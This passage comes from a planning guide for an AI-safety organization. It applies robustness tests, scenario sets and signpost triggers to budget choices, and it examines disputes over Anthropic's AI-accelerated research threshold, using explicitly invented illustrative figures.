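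This illustration uses twelve futures, which combine the organization's three trajectories with whether its income holds up or halves and whether developers let it test models before release. Without early access, quick work achieves half as much (an invented figure). The scores below use the same payoffs and square-root returns as the budget split, and a score under 5 counts as failure.

| | Acceleration | Steady progress | Slowdown |
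|---|---|---|---|
| Full income, early access | 8.9 | 8.0 | 6.6 |
| Half income, early access | 6.3 | 5.7 | **4.7** |
| Full income, no access | **4.7** | 5.9 | 5.8 |
| Half income, no access | **3.3** | **4.2** | **4.1** |

The plan fails in five futures, but no trajectory of AI progress is enough to make it fail by itself. With full income, it fails only if progress accelerates and developers also withhold their models. The staff have spent weeks on the probability of acceleration and perhaps an afternoon on access to models. It now looks as though they should have spent most of that time on access.

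Suppose the organization spends 5% of its budget on tests that also work on openly released models, and this lets quick work keep 75% of its value without early access. The score for acceleration with full income and no access rises from 4.7 to 6.6, but the plan loses about 2.5% of its output whenever access continues. The plan still fails in four scenarios, all with half the income. The organization's $2 million in savings would raise all four scores above 5, but only for a year.

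### Does robustness hide the probabilities?

Critics object that this method assumes probabilities without stating them. Counting failures treats the twelve futures as equally likely, which gives slowdown a one-in-three chance when the organization puts it at 16%. The count can also favor overly cautious plans. An even split between quick work and training scores 7.8 under acceleration with full income and access, compared with 8.9 for the 70 to 30 split, and its expected value is about 4% lower. Yet the count makes it look more robust, because it fails in only three of the twelve futures.

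Lempert and his colleagues reply that probabilities still have a place, at the end, once the analysis has narrowed the question. By the organization's weights, the tests for open models cost 0.21 points if access continues and gain 1.40 if it ends. They are worth buying if the chance of losing access is above

0.21 / (0.21 + 1.40) = 13%

Two colleagues who put that chance at 20% and 50% can stop arguing and buy the tests.

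This answers the complaint about hidden probabilities better than the complaint about timidity. A plan that far exceeds the pass mark counts the same as one that barely meets it, so cautious plans will tend to win wherever planners only count passes. Comparing regret in each future helps, because regret includes the gains a cautious plan misses.

### Three ready-made sets of futures

People who invent their own test futures tend to stay close to what they already expect. Three public sets of scenarios can help, but none includes probabilities, so the organization has to supply its own.

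The OECD scenarios describe four futures for 2030, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. Hobbs and colleagues built them from published research, interviews with nine experts, foresight exercises and trend extrapolation, using information up to October 2025. The experts mostly expected progress to fall between the slower and continued scenarios, though with low confidence. The OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025* notes that the scenarios fed into the International AI Safety Report 2026, whose writers had advised on the scenarios. Agreement between the scenarios and the report is therefore weaker confirmation than it would be if they were independent.

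The scenarios include task lengths, which make it easy to check whether they are out of date. By mid-2030, models would complete 4-hour software tasks half the time if progress stalled, 2-day tasks if it slowed, and 24-day tasks if it continued. Models had nearly reached the stall figure when the paper came out, since the paper itself puts GPT-5 at 217 minutes. Kinniment and colleagues have since measured up to 27 hours, on a different set of tasks. That is more than three working days, which would already exceed the figure for slower progress. The paper's arithmetic fits 24-hour days better, though, which would put the best models a little over halfway to that figure with three and a half years to go. A test of the plan against a stall would now need to start from the models of late 2026.

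The newer British set, the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), has two scenarios in which progress slows, two in which it continues, and one in which it takes off. The method dates from 2023, when officials and more than 70 experts chose five major uncertainties and gave each two extreme outcomes. They removed the incoherent combinations, which left 13 of the original 32, and the experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The 2026 update adds job losses as a separate uncertainty.

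The first British set of scenarios took until April 2025 to appear, and its replacement followed 14 months later. The new set may last longer because it describes what AI can do relative to people in 2030 rather than tracking particular models. It includes no scenario in which progress stalls, on the assumption that capabilities will keep rising even if progress slows a lot. Open Frontier, one of its slower futures, shows how a slowdown could still be dangerous, because AI spreads widely and many of the harms are hard to contain with security measures. The scenarios leave out any action by the British government, so the organization's policy staff can add a proposed law and see what changes.

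The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, published five scenarios with two endings each. CFG began with 25 factors and kept nine, such as whether AI can at least triple the speed of AI research as a whole. Treating each factor as a yes-or-no question gives 512 combinations, which CFG cut down and grouped by judgment. For example, it dropped the case where powerful open models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale. CFG said this case isn't unlikely, but dropped it because misuse matters more to policymakers. The share of scenarios that contain an outcome therefore doesn't show how probable that outcome is. Likewise, passing four out of five tests in the British set doesn't mean a plan is 80% safe.

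CFG stopped updating its content in April 2025, and the Plateau scenario in its *The future of AI* no longer matches events. In that story, a shortage of data and a collapse in investment have flattened progress by late 2026, but time horizons are doubling in under four months and Nvidia's sales have doubled in a year. Coding agents have become routine in software teams, as in the story. The scenario is still worth using if planners move the start of the plateau to 2028. In one of its endings, a single huge training run restarts progress and hackers soon obtain the results. An organization that had just dismissed its model testers would be poorly prepared for that.

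### Preparing the switch in advance

A plan that does well in every test may not exist, or may be mediocre in all of them. Marjolijn Haasnoot, Jan Kwakkel and colleagues developed an alternative for Dutch water management in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (2013). Planners take a few early actions that are useful in most futures, and work out the conditions in which each would no longer be good enough. They prepare the next action in advance, choose an indicator to watch, called a signpost, and switch when it reaches a set level. For example, a dike might be high enough until the sea has risen by half a metre. Planners can work out that limit without knowing what year the sea will reach it.

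The organization's model tests have a similar limit. It can afford to have experts time each task until the time horizon reaches about a month of work, or 167 hours (an invented limit), which would be in September 2027 at the latest pace. Suppose a cheaper kind of test takes six months to build. The organization then has to start before the old tests fail:

trigger = level at which the action fails / 2^(lead time / doubling time)

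With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the trigger is 167 / 2^(6/3.6), or about 53 hours. With a doubling time of seven months, it is about 92 hours. Starting early has little downside here, so the organization uses 53. Models would go from 27 hours in November 2026 to 53 hours around March 2027, so the organization would need to decide in the coming winter, even though the tests should last until autumn.

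The organization has to make some preparations now. A three-year grant needs a break clause from the start, because the organization can't add one after the trigger occurs. Two of the people who train researchers could learn to run model tests, and donors could agree in advance to let the organization move their money between programmes.

### Was Anthropic's threshold met?

A usable signpost has five parts: a measure, a threshold, a source, a review date and an action. If any part is vague, people may dispute it just when the organization needs to act. Anthropic's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" shows how this happens.

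According to Cotra, the version in force since July 2026 has two conditions. Anthropic must see, or expect to see, overall capabilities progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to AI research. It must also be plausible that automated research, rather than more computing power or other inputs, is the cause.

Anthropic's public position changed from "not yet" in August to "may imminently meet" in its filing to go public. Its private August report was less definite than its public statement that month. Brinsa writes that Anthropic estimated a figure just below 2 and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still called exceeding 2 "plausible". METR found it plausible that the July models had already crossed what it calls the early warning threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's October estimate that Anthropic had crossed the line, though not everyone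 on the METR team shared that estimate.

Much of this disagreement comes from the wording, which doesn't specify how to measure "overall capabilities" or what period to use for the "fastest sustained rate". METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks. Anthropic's internal index has recently risen by about 29 points a year, so the pace has doubled if the earlier rate was 14.5 points or less. METR's comparison implies an earlier rate of about 15. The answer therefore depends on a difference of half a point a year, which is far too small for anyone to measure. Brinsa adds that Anthropic's progress was rather slow for a stretch before late 2025, which may make the speedup look larger than it is. Using Anthropic's fastest earlier period as the baseline would put the speedup further below a doubling.

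Cotra's reading still seems better. The policy counts progress Anthropic expects as well as progress it has observed, and "plausibly" sets a low standard for the cause, which METR's guess of about 80% easily meets. But an outside organization can't make Anthropic agree, so it shouldn't make its own plan depend on Anthropic's announcement.

The source is also a problem because Anthropic applies the threshold to itself and can rewrite it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated research among the changes since the previous report. The previous report relied on a staff survey. When METR (2026) reviewed it in May, it found the sample too small to show much and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. METR asked for indicators that would give earlier warning. The later figure of a 12-fold speed-up comes from Slack polls in which staff voted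 with emoji.

A signpost also needs to be able to change enough to show a shift in the pace of progress. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude now writes a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic adds to its products and systems. That share can't rise much further, so it would barely change if progress sped up again.

### When one estimate gives two answers

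Suppose the organization had written, "If the pace reaches 1.5 times the old trend, move money to quick work." METR's main estimate of 1.9 for Anthropic would trigger the switch, but its estimate of 1.4 for all developers would not. Other ways of analysing Anthropic's scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, so staff who wanted or opposed the switch could find an analysis to support their view. The organization has to specify the developers, the baseline and the method before it sees the estimate.

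The same thing happens when the trigger is a probability. The table shows what would change if the organization raised quick work from 70% to 90% of its budget:

| | Acceleration | Steady progress | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in score | +0.89 | −1.06 | −1.86 |
| Multiplied by leverage | +1.33 | −1.06 | −1.12 |

If the staff fully trust METR's report, their probabilities are 57%, 35% and 8%, and the move gains about 0.3 points. If they give it less weight because of the redactions, the probabilities are 42%, 42% and 16%, and the move loses slightly. Retraining people and breaking commitments might subtract 0.2 points (also invented) from either result, so the organization should move only if it trusts the report fully.

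The organization discounted the report, so it stays at 70%. But the decision is close, and one more piece of independent evidence could change it, which is a good reason to prepare for the switch now.

### False alarms and late switches

Suppose the best model's index score rises by 20 points a year under steady progress and 30 under acceleration, and that measurement error and the timing of releases add a typical error of 4 points to a year's gain. All three figures are invented. The choice of threshold then trades one kind of mistake against the other:

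| Switch if the year's gain is at least | False alarm under steady progress | Missed acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 22 points | 31% | 2% |
| 25 points | 11% | 11% |
| 28 points | 2% | 31% |

The right row depends on how much the organization loses from each mistake. For the move from 70% to 90%, a false alarm under steady progress loses 1.06 points plus the loss from making the move, and a missed acceleration loses 1.33. These losses are close, so the middle row is suitable. An easy, reversible step, such as asking contractors when they are free, should have the lower threshold of 22.

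Requiring 25 points in two readings instead of one cuts false alarms from 11% to about 1% if the errors in the readings are independent, but it raises missed accelerations from 11% to 20% and delays every correct switch. When Claude Mythos Preview scored far above trend, an immediate switch would have relied on what might have been a single jump, but waiting for the unreleased models to confirm a faster pace took until November. Mowshowitz reports that the estimate rose in the meantime, from at least 1.5 in one of Anthropic's reports to about 1.7 in another and then 1.9. A single trigger set at 2 would not have gone off during that time.

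A second measure helps only if it can't raise a false alarm of its own, so a revenue signpost should follow each company separately. Companies can't inflate revenue by tuning models to benchmarks, but their combined growth can rise even when no company speeds up. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, puts the combined revenue growth of leading AI companies at 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and 8-fold a year so far in 2026. But Todd also points out that OpenAI has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. Suppose one company always grows 3.5-fold a year and the other tenfold, and the faster one starts with a tenth of their combined revenue. Their combined growth is 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third.

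### The organization's signposts

The organization settles on six. The thresholds are invented, and the index is Epoch AI's, for the best model from any developer.

| Possible change | Measure and threshold | Source | Review | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | Index gain of at least 25 points in 12 months | Epoch AI | January and July | Raise quick work to 90% of the budget |
| Tests about to become unaffordable | Time horizon of 53 hours | METR | Every three months | Start building cheaper tests |
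| Slowdown | Index gain of 15 points or less in 12 months, at two reviews running | Epoch AI | January and July | Cut quick work to 50% and train more researchers |
| Deliberate restraint | Capability research's share of computing halves at two leading developers | Independent auditors | Within a week of any agreement | Move policy staff and grants to checking compliance, and keep the testers |
| Loss of funding for AI | Two of the four biggest spenders cut next year's plans by 10% | Company results | Every three months | Hold the $2 million for the training programme |
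| Loss of access | A leading developer refuses two requests in a row | The organization's own records | Monthly | Move testing to open models |

The slowdown signpost needs two readings, rather than the one needed for acceleration, because a six-month delay does less harm when progress is slow. Training takes three years to produce benefits anyway, and a slowdown leaves time for it. Restraint has its own row because a pause can end within weeks, and an organization that had let its testers go could not rehire them that fast.

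Each row also needs the name of someone who can start the action without calling a board meeting. That person should check whether the source has changed its method since the last review. For example, a planner who compared METR's time horizons from before and after it changed its tasks in January could have triggered a switch even though no model had changed. If a source revises its scale, the organization should recalculate the old values before comparing them with new ones. If it can't, it should skip that review and rely on the other rows.

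Public signposts will always lag because companies use their best models internally before releasing them. Brinsa notes that METR could date unreleased models by the day most Anthropic employees got access to them, which outsiders can't do. If models are released three months after internal use begins and the true pace is 30 points a year, the best model inside a company is 7 or 8 points ahead of the index. The organization could ask developers for internal access dates as part of its testing agreements. Until it gets them, it has to add three months to the lead time when calculating a trigger. For the cheaper tests, that lowers the trigger from 53 hours to about 30, so the organization should start building them almost at once.
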